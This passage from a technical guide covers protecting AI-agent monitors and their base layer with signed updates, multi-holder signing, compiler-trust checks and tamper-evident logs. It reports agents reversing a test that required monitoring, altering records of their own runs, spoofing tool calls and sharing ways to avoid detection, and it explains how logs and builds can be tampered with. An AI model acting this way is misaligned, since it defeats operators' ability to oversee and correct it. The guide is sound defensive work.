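Here *f* is the operation as it would run if the agent had its own machine. The left-hand condition means that the agent's part changes exactly as it would on that machine, whatever the monitor is doing. The right-hand condition means that nothing the agent does changes the monitor's part. Both conditions must also hold with the agent and monitor swapped, and four more conditions cover devices and the choice of the next operation.

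### What a machine-checked proof covers

The best-known proof of this kind is for seL4, a microkernel, meaning a kernel that handles only a few functions such as separating memory and passing messages. Drivers and file systems run outside it as ordinary programs. Klein (2009) reports how seL4 was verified with a proof assistant. The kernel had about 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly. Writing it took roughly two person-years. The proof took about 20, of which 11 were spent on seL4 itself and the rest on reusable tools and methods. At 11 person-years for 8,700 lines, proving a kernel of a million lines would take about 1,300 person-years, and probably more, because the parts of a large kernel interact in more ways.

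The team proved that the C code does what an abstract specification describes and nothing else. This rules out whole classes of common errors, such as writing past the end of a buffer. According to *seL4*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, the proof assumed that the compiler, the assembly code, the hardware and the code that starts the kernel were correct. The seL4 project has since extended the proof to the binary code, which removes the need to trust the compiler. It has also shown that the specification implies security properties, including integrity, which means that a program cannot change data without permission. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* notes that the proof reaches the binary only for some processor architectures, so an operator should check what it covers on hers.

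A proof about a kernel does not cover the processor beneath it or the monitor running above it. A flaw like those in AMD's processors could break even a proven kernel. Trustworthy Systems' *The Proof* warns that formal proofs establish "exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean". In 2011, the US National Security Agency stopped certifying separation kernels against its own standard because conformance alone did not give enough confidence in the larger systems that contained them.

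Most operators of AI agents will keep using Linux and a common hypervisor because their GPUs and tools require them. They can still apply Rushby's idea by running the monitor in its own virtual machine and stripping the host of everything the virtual machines do not need. A web interface for administration, for example, may well add more code to the trusted computing base than all of seL4 contains.

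### A checklist for judging a base layer

An engineer can settle most of these points in a day or two on a spare machine:

1. Ask which code runs first and who can change it. "The firmware" is an incomplete answer, since administrators can often update firmware.
2. Install a bootloader with an invalid signature. The machine should refuse to start it.
3. Install a correctly signed operating system without the monitor. If it starts, a remote checker should reject the machine's measurements and withhold its passwords.
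4. Add a harmless word to the kernel's command line and restart. The checker should notice this as well.
5. Change one byte of the system image on the disk and read the file. The read should fail. If it succeeds and only a line in a log appears, someone has set dm-verity to ignore errors.
6. From an administrator's account in the agent's virtual machine, try to write to a page that holds kernel code. The hypervisor should block the attempt and report it.
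7. Find out how long a machine may run without a restart. An intruder's changes to memory can last that long if nothing inspects memory from outside.
8. List everyone on whom the attestation depends, including the chip's manufacturer and the company that houses the server. If the monitor is supposed to check one of them, the attestation is poor evidence about that party.
9. Count the lines of code that could change the monitor if they failed, and ask who has analysed them. If the answer is nobody, removing code may help more than adding another check.

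## Update the base layer without opening it to the system above

Someone will eventually find a flaw in the hypervisor or the monitor. If nobody can change the base layer, an agent that can exploit the flaw will be able to do so for as long as the machine runs. But if the operator can replace the faulty program, an intruder or an agent may be able to use the same update mechanism to install something else.

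Engineers can't remove this conflict, but they can separate delivering an update from authorising it. If the base layer accepts an image only when the right people have signed it, it matters little who delivers the image, and even the agent could download it. It is harder to ensure that the signers know what they are signing and that nobody can reinstall an old image with a known flaw.

### From a proposed change to a running system

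Suppose a monitor crashes whenever a program opens a file with an unusually long name. The monitor is part of a write-protected system image, release 41, and the engineers want to fix the crash in release 42.

An engineer or an agent writes the fix in a separate copy of the source code and proposes it as a change. Someone else then reads every changed line, including the tests and the scripts that build the image. Reviewers tend to skip the scripts, but one line there can leave the monitor out of the image.

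Two machines with different administrators then build the image. In a reproducible build, the same source code, tools and settings always produce the same image, bit for bit, so the two hashes should match. Ordinary builds are rarely reproducible at first, because compilers and packaging tools insert the time or the folder name, or add files in whatever order the disk lists them. Engineers have to find and remove each of these differences.

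The key holders compare the hashes and sign. The server has room for two system images, in areas A and B. While it runs release 41 from A, the installer writes release 42 to B, so a power failure during the write leaves release 41 intact. The base layer reads B back from the disk and checks the signatures with public keys that the system above cannot change. It then starts the machine from B once, on trial. If the new monitor reports to another machine within, say, five minutes, B becomes the default. Otherwise a hardware timer restarts the machine from A.

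Release 41 still has a valid signature, so an intruder who can write to the disk could reinstall it and use the old flaw. To prevent this, the machine keeps a counter that can only go up, either in the TPM or in fuses on a chip. Each image contains a signed security version number, and the machine rejects any image whose number is below the counter. If release 41 has number 6 and release 42 has number 7, raising the counter to 7 permanently blocks release 41. Chips have a limited number of fuses, so engineers usually raise the security version only when a release fixes a security flaw.

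The counter conflicts with keeping the old release as a fallback. If the engineers raise it before the trial and release 42 fails, the machine has no image it is allowed to start. If they wait a month, an intruder can bring back release 41 during that time. A reasonable compromise is to raise it after a few days of normal running, once area A also holds a copy of release 42. Until then, the service that hands out passwords can refuse any machine whose attestation report shows release 41.

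| Step | What can go wrong | How it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed change | It does more than its description mentions | Changes in files unrelated to the description |
| Review | The reviewer approves without reading | Approval of long changes within a minute or two |
| Build | An intruder has altered a build machine | The two hashes differ, unless both machines have the same fault |
| Signing | A thief uses a key, or a holder signs the wrong hash | A signature that no holder can account for, or one that fits neither build |
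| Installation | The disk fills up or the power fails | The image in area B does not match its hash |
| Check | The checking program runs where the agent can change it | The machine reports success, but attestation shows another version |
| Switch | The new system starts without a working monitor | No report arrives, and the machine returns to area A |
| Counter | Nobody raises it | The old release still starts on a spare machine |

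The build needs as much protection as the source code. In 2020, intruders altered a SolarWinds product while the software company's build system was compiling it. The company signed the result and sent it to thousands of customers. A second build under another administrator would probably have produced a different hash.

### Several key holders

If one person holds the signing key, anyone who steals it can authorise an image. Many organisations therefore require signatures from two of three holders. The machine can store three public keys and count the valid signatures. Alternatively, the holders can use a threshold scheme, in which any two of them jointly compute a single signature and nobody ever has the whole key.

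Suppose each key has a 1% chance of compromise in a year, independently of the others. An intruder needs either exactly two keys or all three:

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ = 0.000297 + 0.000001 = 0.000298.

Requiring two of three signatures puts the risk at about 0.03%, compared with 1% for a single key. Requiring all three would reduce it to 0.0001%, but then losing any one key would stop all updates. If holders also lose keys at a rate of 1% a year, updates would stop in about 3% of years. With the two-of-three rule, updates stop only if at least two holders lose their keys, which would happen in about 0.03% of years.

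The calculation assumes that each key is compromised independently, and an AI agent can easily break that assumption. Suppose two of the holders use the same coding agent, which has access to their signing keys, and the whole 1% risk to each key comes from someone taking over that agent. An intruder then gets both keys or neither. The chance of getting two keys is 1%, the same as with one holder, so the third key no longer helps.

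Even a small shared risk dominates the total. If the agent gives an intruder both keys in only 0.1% of years, and the keys otherwise fail independently as before, the total is about

0.1% + 0.03% = 0.13%.

More than three quarters of the risk then comes from the agent, although it is a tenth as likely to fail as any single key.

An intruder may not need the keys if the keyholders all rely on the same screen to see what they are signing. The cryptocurrency exchange Bybit lost about $1.5 billion this way in February 2025. Several people had to approve each transfer, but they used the same web interface, which displayed an ordinary transfer while they signed a different one.

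For a base layer, each holder should therefore get the hash from a different build machine and sign on a device that runs no agent. A small hardware token that displays the hash and requires someone to press a button is suitable, since an agent can't press the button. The token helps only if the holder compares the whole hash with one from another source, which is tedious and easy to skip.

### Changes that the source code does not show

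Reviewers read source code, but the machine runs the compiler's output. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, explained in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* why reading the source code may not be enough.

A compiler is usually compiled with an earlier version of itself. Thompson described a C compiler with a hidden addition that detected the Unix login program and made it accept a secret password. Anyone who read the compiler's source code would notice this, so he made a second addition that detected when the compiler was compiling its own source code and inserted both additions into the result. After compiling this version once, he could delete the additions from the source code, and every later compiler built from the clean source with an altered compiler would also be altered. A compiler could similarly detect a monitor's source code and leave out one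 of its alarms.

Thompson said he had read about the possibility in an Air Force critique of the Multics operating system, but he could no longer find the critique. Paul Karger and Roger Schell, the officer who had managed Anderson's study, described such a compiler in their 1974 evaluation of Multics.

Reproducible builds do not solve this problem by themselves. If both build machines use the same altered compiler, they will produce the same altered image, and the hashes will match. David A. Wheeler worked out a test that uses a second, independent compiler, which he called diverse double-compiling. Let *S* be the source code of the suspect compiler *C*, and *T* a compiler that other people wrote. The test has four steps:

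1. Compile *S* with *T*. The result, *X*, contains different instructions from *C*, because *T* translates differently, but it should behave as *S* describes.
2. Compile *S* with *X*, and call the result *Y*.
3. Compile *S* with *C*, and call the result *C′*.
4. Compare *Y* and *C′* bit by bit.

If *C* has not been tampered with, *C* and *X* are two translations of the same program. Given the same input, they must produce the same output, so *Y* and *C′* are identical. If *C* contains Thompson's additions, it copies them into *C′*. *Y* lacks them because neither *T* nor *S* contained them, so the comparison fails.

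*T* can be old and slow, since it only has to translate *S* correctly. The test misses hidden additions only if *T* also inserts them when it compiles *S*, so an intruder would need access to two unrelated compilers. Wheeler applied the method to several compilers, including GCC, which developers use to compile Linux. The test requires a compiler that always gives the same output for the same input. It proves only that the compiler matches its source code, so someone still has to read *S*.

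Most operators probably face less risk from Thompson's attack than from an intruder on a build machine, who can achieve the same result with much less effort. They could start with two independent builds and use different compilers later. Adding Wheeler's test sooner makes sense if agents can install or modify compilers, because one agent may then be able to alter the compiler on both build machines.

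### When the keys themselves expire

An operator sometimes has to replace the keys that authorise updates. This is harder than replacing a program, because the machine uses its existing keys to check new ones. Microsoft had to do it in 2026, when its 2011 certificates for Windows Secure Boot began to expire. A certificate is a signed file containing a public key, its owner's name and an end date. According to Microsoft's *Windows Secure Boot certificate expiration and CA updates* (2025), every Windows device had carried the same set of certificates since Secure Boot was introduced.

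The firmware keeps one list of what may run before Windows starts and another of what may not. Changing either list requires a Key Enrollment Key (KEK), and changing the KEKs requires the Platform Key, which usually belongs to the computer's manufacturer. Microsoft's KEK certificate expired on 24 June 2026 and its certificate for other companies' boot software on 27 June. The certificate for Windows' own bootloader expired on 19 October.

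Much like a rollback counter, the list of forbidden software keeps a computer from starting an old bootloader that has a valid signature but a known flaw. According to Windows Latest's *Microsoft answers what you must do as Windows 11 Secure Boot deadline* (2026), Microsoft could no longer sign new entries with the old KEK after it expired. A computer without the new KEK still starts and gets ordinary Windows updates, so its user will probably notice nothing, but the computer may keep accepting bootloaders that Microsoft has since found to be unsafe.

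Microsoft sent out the new certificates in stages through Windows Update. It grouped devices by details as specific as firmware version and date, so two computers of the same model could be in different groups. It judged how safe the change was for each group and paused the update for those with a known problem. Some computers could not take the automatic update, and Microsoft (2026) warns that their manufacturers may no longer provide the firmware they need.

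The June dates passed without a mass outage, according to Centrum.cz's Czech report *Certifikáty oficiálně vyprší už v říjnu 2026*. But the rollout was still under way on 8 September, and Microsoft had not published how many computers lacked the new certificates, so it is difficult to say how well the replacement went overall.

Windows Latest's *Microsoft admits it can't fix Windows 11 Secure Boot problems* (2026) covers an online question session on 15 July where administrators described some of the failures. One, who managed more than 7,000 HP laptops, forced the new certificates onto a test laptop with recent firmware, and BitLocker, Windows' disk encryption, required a recovery key every time. On these laptops, BitLocker released its key only if the TPM's measurements had the expected values. Reinstalling older firmware fixed the problem. Another administrator had about 700 HP laptops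 that accepted new entries in the list of permitted software but not the new KEK. On some older models, the firmware's memory was too small for the new certificates. People mostly attend such a session because something has gone wrong, so these cases don't show how common the failures are.

They also support raising the rollback counter late. If the newer firmware had raised a counter as soon as it was installed, the administrator could not have returned to the version that worked. An operator who ties passwords or disk keys to measurements should approve the new measurements before an update, or the machine may lock its owner out.

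Windows applies the certificate changes through a scheduled task that runs at startup and every 12 hours. Microsoft notes in its troubleshooting advice that the changes stop if someone disables the task. An agent with administrator rights could presumably disable it and keep the base layer out of date, though it couldn't add its own certificate, because the firmware checks the signatures. Another machine should therefore check which version is running and raise an alarm if it is out of date.

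The next certificates to expire, in May and June 2027, are the ones Windows computers use to verify Microsoft's update servers. Help Net Security's *Windows PCs missing key updates could lose security fixes in 2027* (2026) reports that computers without the replacements will lose access to Windows Update, although administrators can restore it on supported systems by installing the required update another way. Operators should deliver a new key well before the old one expires, and test installing it manually in case some machines miss it.

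### A key left in the wrong position

In 2017, malware called Triton attacked the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in the Middle East. These controllers shut the plant down in an emergency, much as a monitor may stop an agent, but do not otherwise run it. The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) explains that Triton changed the controllers' firmware in memory and gave the attackers complete remote control of the safety system.

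Each controller had a switch turned with a physical key. The controller accepted new programs from an engineer's workstation when the switch was in the Program position, and rejected outside attempts to change its program when it was in the Run position. The security company Dragos writes in *Value of PLC Key Switch Monitoring to Keep Critical Systems More Secure* that the key was in the Program position, and that the attack would have failed in the Run position. The controllers' manufacturer, Schneider Electric, also said the malware could be loaded only in the Program position, according to Automation World's *Triton Gone Wild*. Its security guidance told customers never to leave a controller in that position, and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security repeated this advice in a December 2017 alert.

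A manufacturer has some interest in pointing to a customer's mistake, and the key was not the only weakness. The attackers had already reached the safety system through the plant's other networks, and Schneider Electric fixed a vulnerability in the controller in 2018. But turning the key back after maintenance would have taken almost no effort. The plant avoided worse damage because bugs in Triton caused an anomaly that several controllers detected, and the plant shut down automatically.

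The FBI recommends regular audits of the keys and an alarm on the operators' screens whenever a switch is in the Program position. Advice differs on the intermediate Remote position. MITRE's *Operating Mode Restriction* accepts it for normal operation, while Dragos, writing about controllers from another manufacturer, calls it the most vulnerable state because someone can edit the program while the program is controlling live equipment. For a base layer, it seems safer to follow Dragos and allow changes only during maintenance.

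A server without a key switch can have the same problem if an administrator leaves a session open after an update or a signing service stays unlocked after a release. Each of these permissions should end automatically, perhaps after two hours, and someone outside the machine should get an alert while it is active. Where a physical switch is available, it is particularly useful against an AI agent, which can't turn it without a person's help.

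### What an agent may do with monitoring code

The update procedure relies on people to review changes, but people now write only a small part of some companies' code. Nolan (2026) reported in *Fortune* that Anthropic's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its shared codebase in May 2026. The figure is Anthropic's own and does not show how much of the company's monitoring code Claude wrote. Still, it suggests that a ban on AI-written code in the base layer would be hard to maintain. A ban would also exclude an agent's fixes for flaws it might find before an intruder does.

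An operator can instead let agents do the work that leads up to an update and keep the decisions for people:

| Right | May the agent have it? | Condition or reason | Cost in speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the code | Yes | Only for agents that need it; keep credentials elsewhere | Almost none |
| Propose a change | Yes | In a separate copy, with each change small enough to read | Large changes take several rounds |
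| Test a change | Yes | On a spare machine without real passwords or signing keys | Little; the final build repeats the tests |
| Approve a change | No | Otherwise an agent could approve its own work or a subagent's | Hours or days of waiting for a reviewer |
| Sign a release | No | The signature is what makes the machine accept the image | Minutes to hours, depending on the holders |
| Install a release | No | An agent could choose when to install it, or leave machines out | A wait for the next maintenance period |

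The agent also must not be able to change the rules about who approves and signs. If those rules are kept in a file in the same repository, an agent with write access could add itself to the list of reviewers.

Read access is the most debatable of the permitted rights. IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) notes that OpenAI's internal agents can inspect the code behind safeguards, and an agent that does so may learn which actions raise no alarm. But agents need to read the code to repair it, and a monitor that depends on a secret design will fail once that design leaks. Operators could let maintenance agents read the monitor's code but withhold from them the examples used to measure how much it catches.

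An agent can run the tests, but its report that they passed doesn't prove it. The build machines should rerun them from the reviewed source code, and people should approve changes to the tests separately. In OpenAI's October case, an agent had reversed the test that required monitoring, so the test would have passed only if the monitor was gone.

Human review takes the most labor. It has already become the bottleneck inside Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Suppose a company merges 1,000 changes a week and has two people spend 45 minutes each reviewing every one. That takes 1,500 hours, or the working week of about 38 people. If only 20 of the changes affect the monitor or the base layer, reviewing those takes 30 hours. The company can probably spare that time if the monitoring code is separate enough from the product for someone to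 tell which 20 they are.

HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor* reports that Anthropic also has an automated Claude reviewer read all proposed changes. In a retrospective analysis, the company found that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. It is useful as an extra check, but it would have missed the other two thirds, and those were accidents that nobody had tried to hide. A reviewer based on the same model as the author may also overlook the same things, so its approval should not replace either of the two human approvals.

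An operator can recover some speed by simplifying the procedure for new rules that only add an alarm. Such a rule could go out the same day with one person's approval, while a change that removes an alarm, a recipient or a data source would go through the full procedure. A small program must be able to tell the two kinds of change apart, which is easy for a list of rules and very hard for general code.

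An urgent correction is the hardest case, because an agent may write it in ten minutes and then wait days for the next release. The operator can keep two signers on call rather than create an emergency route that needs no second signature, because an intruder would look for that route. If the flaw is too dangerous to leave open while the signers read the change, the operator can stop the affected agents in the meantime. This delays the agents' work but gives nobody new permission to alter the base.

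## Keep records that the AI system cannot rewrite

A monitor may work perfectly and still be no help to an investigator months later if someone has changed its log. The operator therefore has to protect the records for as long as anyone may need them, which is usually much longer than the agent's run.

Companies have long avoided having one employee handle the cash and keep the accounts, because that person could take money and then alter the books. An agent that writes its own log could likewise hide what it did. Qin, Schmotz and colleagues reported in a preprint in autumn 2026 that nine of ten combinations of model and harness altered the records of their own runs in at least one test. This doesn't show how often agents do so in ordinary work, but it is reason enough not to let an agent keep the only record.

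Auditing more runs may not make up for weak records. In a working paper covered by Nordqvist (2026) in *AI agent audits depend on records the agent cannot erase*, Joshua Gans and Richard Holden model an agent that can take an unauthorised action and try to hide it. In their model, more frequent audits deter some violations but can lead the agent to hide the others more thoroughly. As an invented example, if a company audits 10% of runs and evidence survives in 80% of violations, it discovers 8% of violations. If it audits 20% of runs and evidence then survives in only 30% of violations, it discovers 6%. With a record the agent cannot alter, doubling the audits would double the share of violations it discovers. Gans and Holden's result is a theoretical prediction, and deployed agents may respond differently.

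### Records that other systems keep

Most actions leave evidence in several places. Suppose an agent uploads a report to a customer's server. The host can record which process read the report and opened a connection, the network gateway can record the destination, time and number of bytes, and the customer's server can record which file arrived and from which account. Only the transcript contains the agent's reasons, but an investigator can check the transcript's facts against the other three records. To hide the upload, the agent would need write access to systems with different administrators. If one administrator account controls both the host and the gateway, their records are not independent.

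Sometimes outsiders can see only the records of the system that an AI agent contacted. Eastern Eye's *What happens when AI agents learn to hide from humans?* reports that two researchers found more than 15,000 edits by AI agents on DseWiki, a German wiki for programmers. The researchers say the agents used the wiki to share ways around OpenAI's restrictions and discuss how to avoid detection. About half of the accounts had names that suggested a link to OpenAI, but this is weak evidence because anyone who opens an account can choose its name. The wiki's server logs are better evidence because the server records where requests come from. Much of the activity came through Microsoft's Azure cloud, which OpenAI uses, but so do many other companies. OpenAI said it could not respond meaningfully because it had not received the findings before publication.

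A receiving system's log is useful only until it is deleted. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion article by a Mitiga executive, notes that organisations typically keep such logs for 90 days. OpenAI notified Australia of a breach after 84 days, which would leave six days to save the evidence. Google took about four months to confirm that Gemini had breached three companies. US federal agencies must keep their logs searchable for six months, according to Federal News Network's *OMB revamps cyber event logging requirements* (2026).

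According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the October advice from NIST, the NSA and CISA recommends that operators monitor the model, harness, host and network, keep agents away from the logs, and keep a record of rejected actions. If an agent tries forty forbidden addresses before it finds a permitted one, a log of only successful requests will contain a single harmless line. TechRadar objects that the four layers omit the systems that issue accounts and access tokens, even though agents act through these systems and do not write their logs.

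### Linking the entries

An intruder or a careless administrator can still change these records later. A hash chain makes such changes detectable by storing a hash with each entry:

*h*(*i*) = *H*(*h*(*i* − 1) ‖ entry *i*).

Each hash covers its own entry and the previous hash, so it depends on everything before it. If someone changes entry 400 in a log of 1,000 entries, the hash stored with that entry no longer matches. Recomputing that hash makes the hash of entry 401 wrong, and so on to the end of the log.

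A TPM extends its registers in the same way, but software cannot set those registers directly. A log's hashes usually sit in the same file as its entries, so someone who can write to the whole file can change entry 400, recompute 601 hashes in a fraction of a second and leave a valid chain. A hash chain in a file the agent can edit therefore protects against little more than accidents.

The remedy is to copy the latest hash to a place the agent can't write to. Suppose the host sends a copy to another company's server every 60 seconds, and an intruder takes over the host at 14:00:59, 59 seconds after the last copy. The intruder can rewrite the entries made since that copy, but if they change any earlier entry, the chain will no longer produce the copied hash. So an intruder can rewrite at most a minute of past entries undetected, which is 60 entries for an agent that takes one action a second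 and 60,000 for a program that opens 1,000 files a second. This limit holds only if a late copy alerts someone. Otherwise, whoever controls the host can withhold copies and keep rewriting entries.

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, tested what each of these measures adds. They edited, deleted and reordered entries at ten places in a simulated log of 10,000. They also forked the log, continuing it in two versions from a common beginning. With a hash chain, their checking program found nine of the ten edits and nine of the ten deletions. It missed the edit and the deletion at the last entry because no later hash depends on that entry. It found no forks because each version of a forked log is internally consistent. When it compared the log with hashes published elsewhere, it found all ten forks.

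The figures for the chain alone overstate how well it detects tampering, because the simulated intruder evidently did not recompute the later hashes. An intruder who did would have gone undetected at all ten places.

A log keeper could fork the log and show a customer one version and an inspector another. To prevent this, the copied hashes should go somewhere both can read them. Bindschaedler and colleagues use a public blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together. For 100,000 entries, with one published hash per 100, they estimate the cost at $6,885 on Ethereum and $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of it. They concede that parties who already agree on an auditor may find another service simpler. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) adds that if the operator runs the append-only log, people still have to trust the operator.

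### Destroying keys and locking storage

Copied hashes leave the last minute exposed. In 1998, Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, described a way to protect each entry as soon as the machine has written it. In outline, the logging machine and a trusted machine start with the same secret key. The logging machine uses the key to compute an authentication code for the first entry, a number that nobody can produce without the key. Then it derives the next key with a one-way function and destroys the old one:

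*k*(*i* + 1) = *H*(*k*(*i*)).

An intruder who arrives after entry 1,000 finds only *k*(1001). To change entry 700 undetected, the intruder would need to recover *k*(700) by running the hash function backwards, and nobody knows a practical way to do that with a good hash function. The trusted machine still has *k*(1), so it can compute every later key and check the whole log. The method also encrypts the entries, so the intruder can't read the old ones.

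The intruder can still delete the last ten entries, but can't replace them without the keys for those entries. The log then stops early or has a gap, and a checker who expects regular entries will notice. The machine also has to destroy the old keys completely. If an administrator's snapshot of a virtual machine includes its memory, the snapshot may contain the key in use at that moment. Anyone who reads that key can compute all the later ones and forge the entries they protect.

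Anyone with the first key can forge the entire log. In a message that Travis H. (2006) forwarded to a mailing list in *Interesting bit of a quote*, Kelsey credited Jason Holt with a version that uses digital signatures, so a checker needs no secret. Kelsey also warned that such logs work only if the logging machine writes accurate entries in the first place.

Write-once storage accepts new records but allows no edits or deletions until a set date. Crosby and Wallach point out in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* that its security depends on the device working correctly, so it makes sense to add a hash chain to check the device. Amazon's cloud storage has one mode in which selected administrators can lift this restriction and another in which nobody can, not even the account owner. If agents have administrator credentials, the operator needs the stricter mode. The drawback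 is that a customer's password recorded by mistake can't be deleted until the set date either.

### Proving one entry among a million

Checking a single entry in a hash chain takes a lot of data. An inspector who wants to confirm entry 500,000 of a million against the latest hash needs all the later entries. At 512 bytes each, the size in the prototype by Bindschaedler and colleagues, that is 256 MB, most of which she has no other reason to see.

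A Merkle tree avoids this by joining the hashes level by level, as dm-verity does, but in pairs, until one hash remains. transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures* calls this hash the tree head. To prove that entry 3 is in a log of eight entries, the log keeper provides three hashes: the hash of entry 4, the joint hash of entries 1 and 2, and the joint hash of entries 5 to 8. The inspector hashes entry 3 herself and combines the result with each of these in turn. If she arrives at the tree head, which she has from another source, the entry is in the log.

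Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof. Since 2²⁰ = 1,048,576, an entry among a million needs 20 hashes, or

20 × 32 bytes = 640 bytes.

A tree also lets the log keeper prove, with little work, that entries have only been added to the log. Suppose the inspector kept the tree head from when the log had four entries. The keeper now gives her the joint hash of entries 5 to 8. She combines it with the old head, and if the first four entries are unchanged, the result matches the new head. Crosby and Wallach require the keeper to prove to auditors both that an entry is still present and that the log is consistent with its earlier versions. Their program, presented in 2009, could add more than 1,750 entries a second and answer more than 8,000 such checks a second.

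Certificate Transparency uses these trees to keep public logs of the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. Anyone can check the logs for wrongly issued certificates. Under IETF's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, anyone who has seen a log's signed timestamp for a certificate can later request proof that the certificate is in the log. If the log can't provide it, they have evidence that the log is not working correctly. A gateway could collect a similar receipt for each entry it submits about an agent. If someone later removed the entry, the receipt, held on another machine, would still show that the log had accepted it.

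Operators don't have to develop these methods themselves. *NovaFabric* (2026) applies them to complete agent sessions and describes its signing methods as established. Trillian, a program from transparency.dev, already implements such a log.

### Three claims about a log

People who rely on a log tend to assume that nobody changed its entries, that none are missing, and that they were true when written. These claims need different evidence:

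| Claim | What supports it | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody changed an entry later | Hash chains or Merkle trees with copies of the latest hash elsewhere; destroyed keys; write-once storage | An intruder rewrites entries made since the last copy |
| No entry is missing | Numbering and receipts for entries once in the log; complete mediation and other systems' records for events that never reached it | The agent uses a route that no recorder covers |
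| An entry was true when written | A recorder that observed the event itself and that the agent does not control | The recorder relied on information from the agent |

Kainan and Hershman's *Agentic process evidence* (2026) notes that a valid signature doesn't show that a record includes every relevant fact or that its claims are true, and that signing doesn't prevent deletion. Bindschaedler and colleagues expressly exclude completeness from their goals. If an action bypasses the recorder, every hash in the log will still be correct.

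To find missing entries, the operator has to compare the log with another record. If the gateway counted 212 connections and the host's log has 210, two are missing. Showing that a log lacks an entry is also harder than showing that it contains one, because the entry could be anywhere in a log ordered by time. Someone has to read the whole log, and Google expects a few dedicated auditors to do this.

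An operator can also block software changes that lack a record. In the design by Kainan and Hershman, a change cannot go into use without a signed record of the agent sessions behind it, which the operator stores in a separate registry. Someone could still delete the record, but the change would then be blocked. Kainan and Hershman have not reported any results from operation. If the recorder runs in the harness, as their design allows, an agent that can alter the harness may be able to leave things out of the record.

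No cryptographic method can show that an entry was true. If an agent writes that all tests passed when it ran none, a hash chain will preserve the false statement. The host can record whether the test program ran and what result it returned, but not whether the tests were any good. Similarly, a mail server can record that a message arrived, but not whether the user wanted it sent. The agent is the only source for its reasons, so the log should record that the agent gave a certain reason. That entry will be accurate even if the reason is false.

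Kainan and Hershman cite an independent review of the Hugging Face incident that found spoofed tool calls in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. The host's process list would show whether a given command ever ran.

If someone takes over the host, its new entries are no more trustworthy than the agent's own, however well the old ones are protected. A signed timestamp from an outside service proves only that an entry existed by a certain time, and the event it records may have happened much earlier.

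### Storage, deletion and access

The hashes themselves take up little space. The full prototype by Bindschaedler and colleagues needed 512 bytes per event, compared with 272 for a plain log, and about 48 microseconds. For 1,000 agents that each take one action a second, this comes to

1,000 × 86,400 × 512 bytes ≈ 44 GB a day,

or about 8 TB in six months. But the simulated events were short. If prompts, reasoning and tool output add up to 20 kilobytes per action, six months of records take about 311 TB.

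Few operators will want to keep all of that in fast storage. OMB's *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility* (2026), a White House memorandum, requires federal agencies to have both hot (fast) and cold (slow) storage. CISA's accompanying guidance distinguishes data that must be immediately searchable, data that only needs to be retrievable, and data that must be immutable, according to Help Net Security's *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government* (2026). For AI agents, an operator could put the hashes and the list of actions in write-once storage and move older transcripts to cheap disks. The hashes can be used to detect any change to a transcript, but not to recover a lost one. CISA also warns against keeping only the processed version of an event. An operator who kept only a summary of a transcript couldn't check it against the original's hash.

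People may have a right to have their personal data deleted, but an append-only log allows no deletions. The usual solution is to keep only hashes in the log, store the encrypted content elsewhere, and delete content by destroying its key. Destroying the key works only if nobody can recompute it. Bindschaedler and colleagues compute each entry's key from a batch key, and the batch keys from a master secret, so anyone who still has the batch key can recompute an entry's key after it is destroyed. Separate random keys take more space but are simpler to destroy.

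The hash of the deleted content also stays in the log. If the content was an eight-digit telephone number, someone could find it within minutes by hashing all 100 million possibilities. To prevent this, the recorder can add a long random number to the content before hashing it, and the operator can destroy that number together with the key. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave open whether such erasure satisfies the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which depends partly on whether the remaining details can be linked to a person. According to MeriTalk, participants in a NIST workshop saw the same tension between preserving prompts for investigations and protecting the sensitive information in them. NIST plans to examine how logging should change for AI incidents but has set no deadline.

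An agent's log records whatever the agent reads, including passwords and private messages, so few people should have access to all of it. If each entry is encrypted with its own key, an auditor investigating three events out of a thousand can receive three keys and read nothing else. The agents should not have access to the monitor's log, because it shows what the monitor notices.

Some operators will use an AI model to search the logs. The model then reads text that agents wrote, which the three US agencies advise treating as a possible attack on the monitor. CISA classifies the output of such tools as derived data, which the operator should store separately from the original records.

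### Testing an existing log

CISA's guidance includes questions for checking whether a logging plan works in practice, such as whether the data arrives in time and whether anyone would notice if logging got worse. An operator can put similar questions to an agent's log with a test project that contains no real data:

1. Carry out twenty numbered actions from the agent's account. Include a file written by a script, a connection opened by a subagent, and an action that the monitor should refuse. Look for all twenty in the host's log, and for those that leave the machine in the gateway's and the receiving system's logs as well.
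2. From the same account, try to edit and delete a test entry, and try to read the keys that protect the log. Every attempt should fail and appear in the log.
3. Change an old entry in a copy of the log, recompute all later hashes and run the checking program. If it accepts the copy, it isn't comparing the log with hashes stored elsewhere.
4. Stop sending out hashes for five minutes and see who gets an alarm.
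5. Ask the administrator of the storage to delete a test record before its date. If the administrator succeeds, so could an agent with the same credentials.
6. Compare the clocks of the host, the gateway and the receiving system. If they differ by a minute, it will be hard to match the records of a busy agent.
7. Store an invented person's data, delete it by the normal procedure and try to recover it from last week's backup. The remaining log should still pass its check.
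8. Give someone who did not work on the project a run from five months ago, and ask for an account of what the agent did, using only the records. Note how long this takes and which questions remain open.

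## Test the monitor and decide what happens when it fails

A monitor that has crashed raises no alarms, and neither does a working monitor whose agent behaves well. Someone who receives only the alarms can't tell the two apart. The US Department of Defense's security guidance for control systems describes an accidental failure in which a software upgrade made a computer restart, the restart kept an alarm from going off, and a fire went undetected for 3.5 hours. An operator needs separate evidence that a monitor is working before relying on its silence.

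### Signals that the monitor is running

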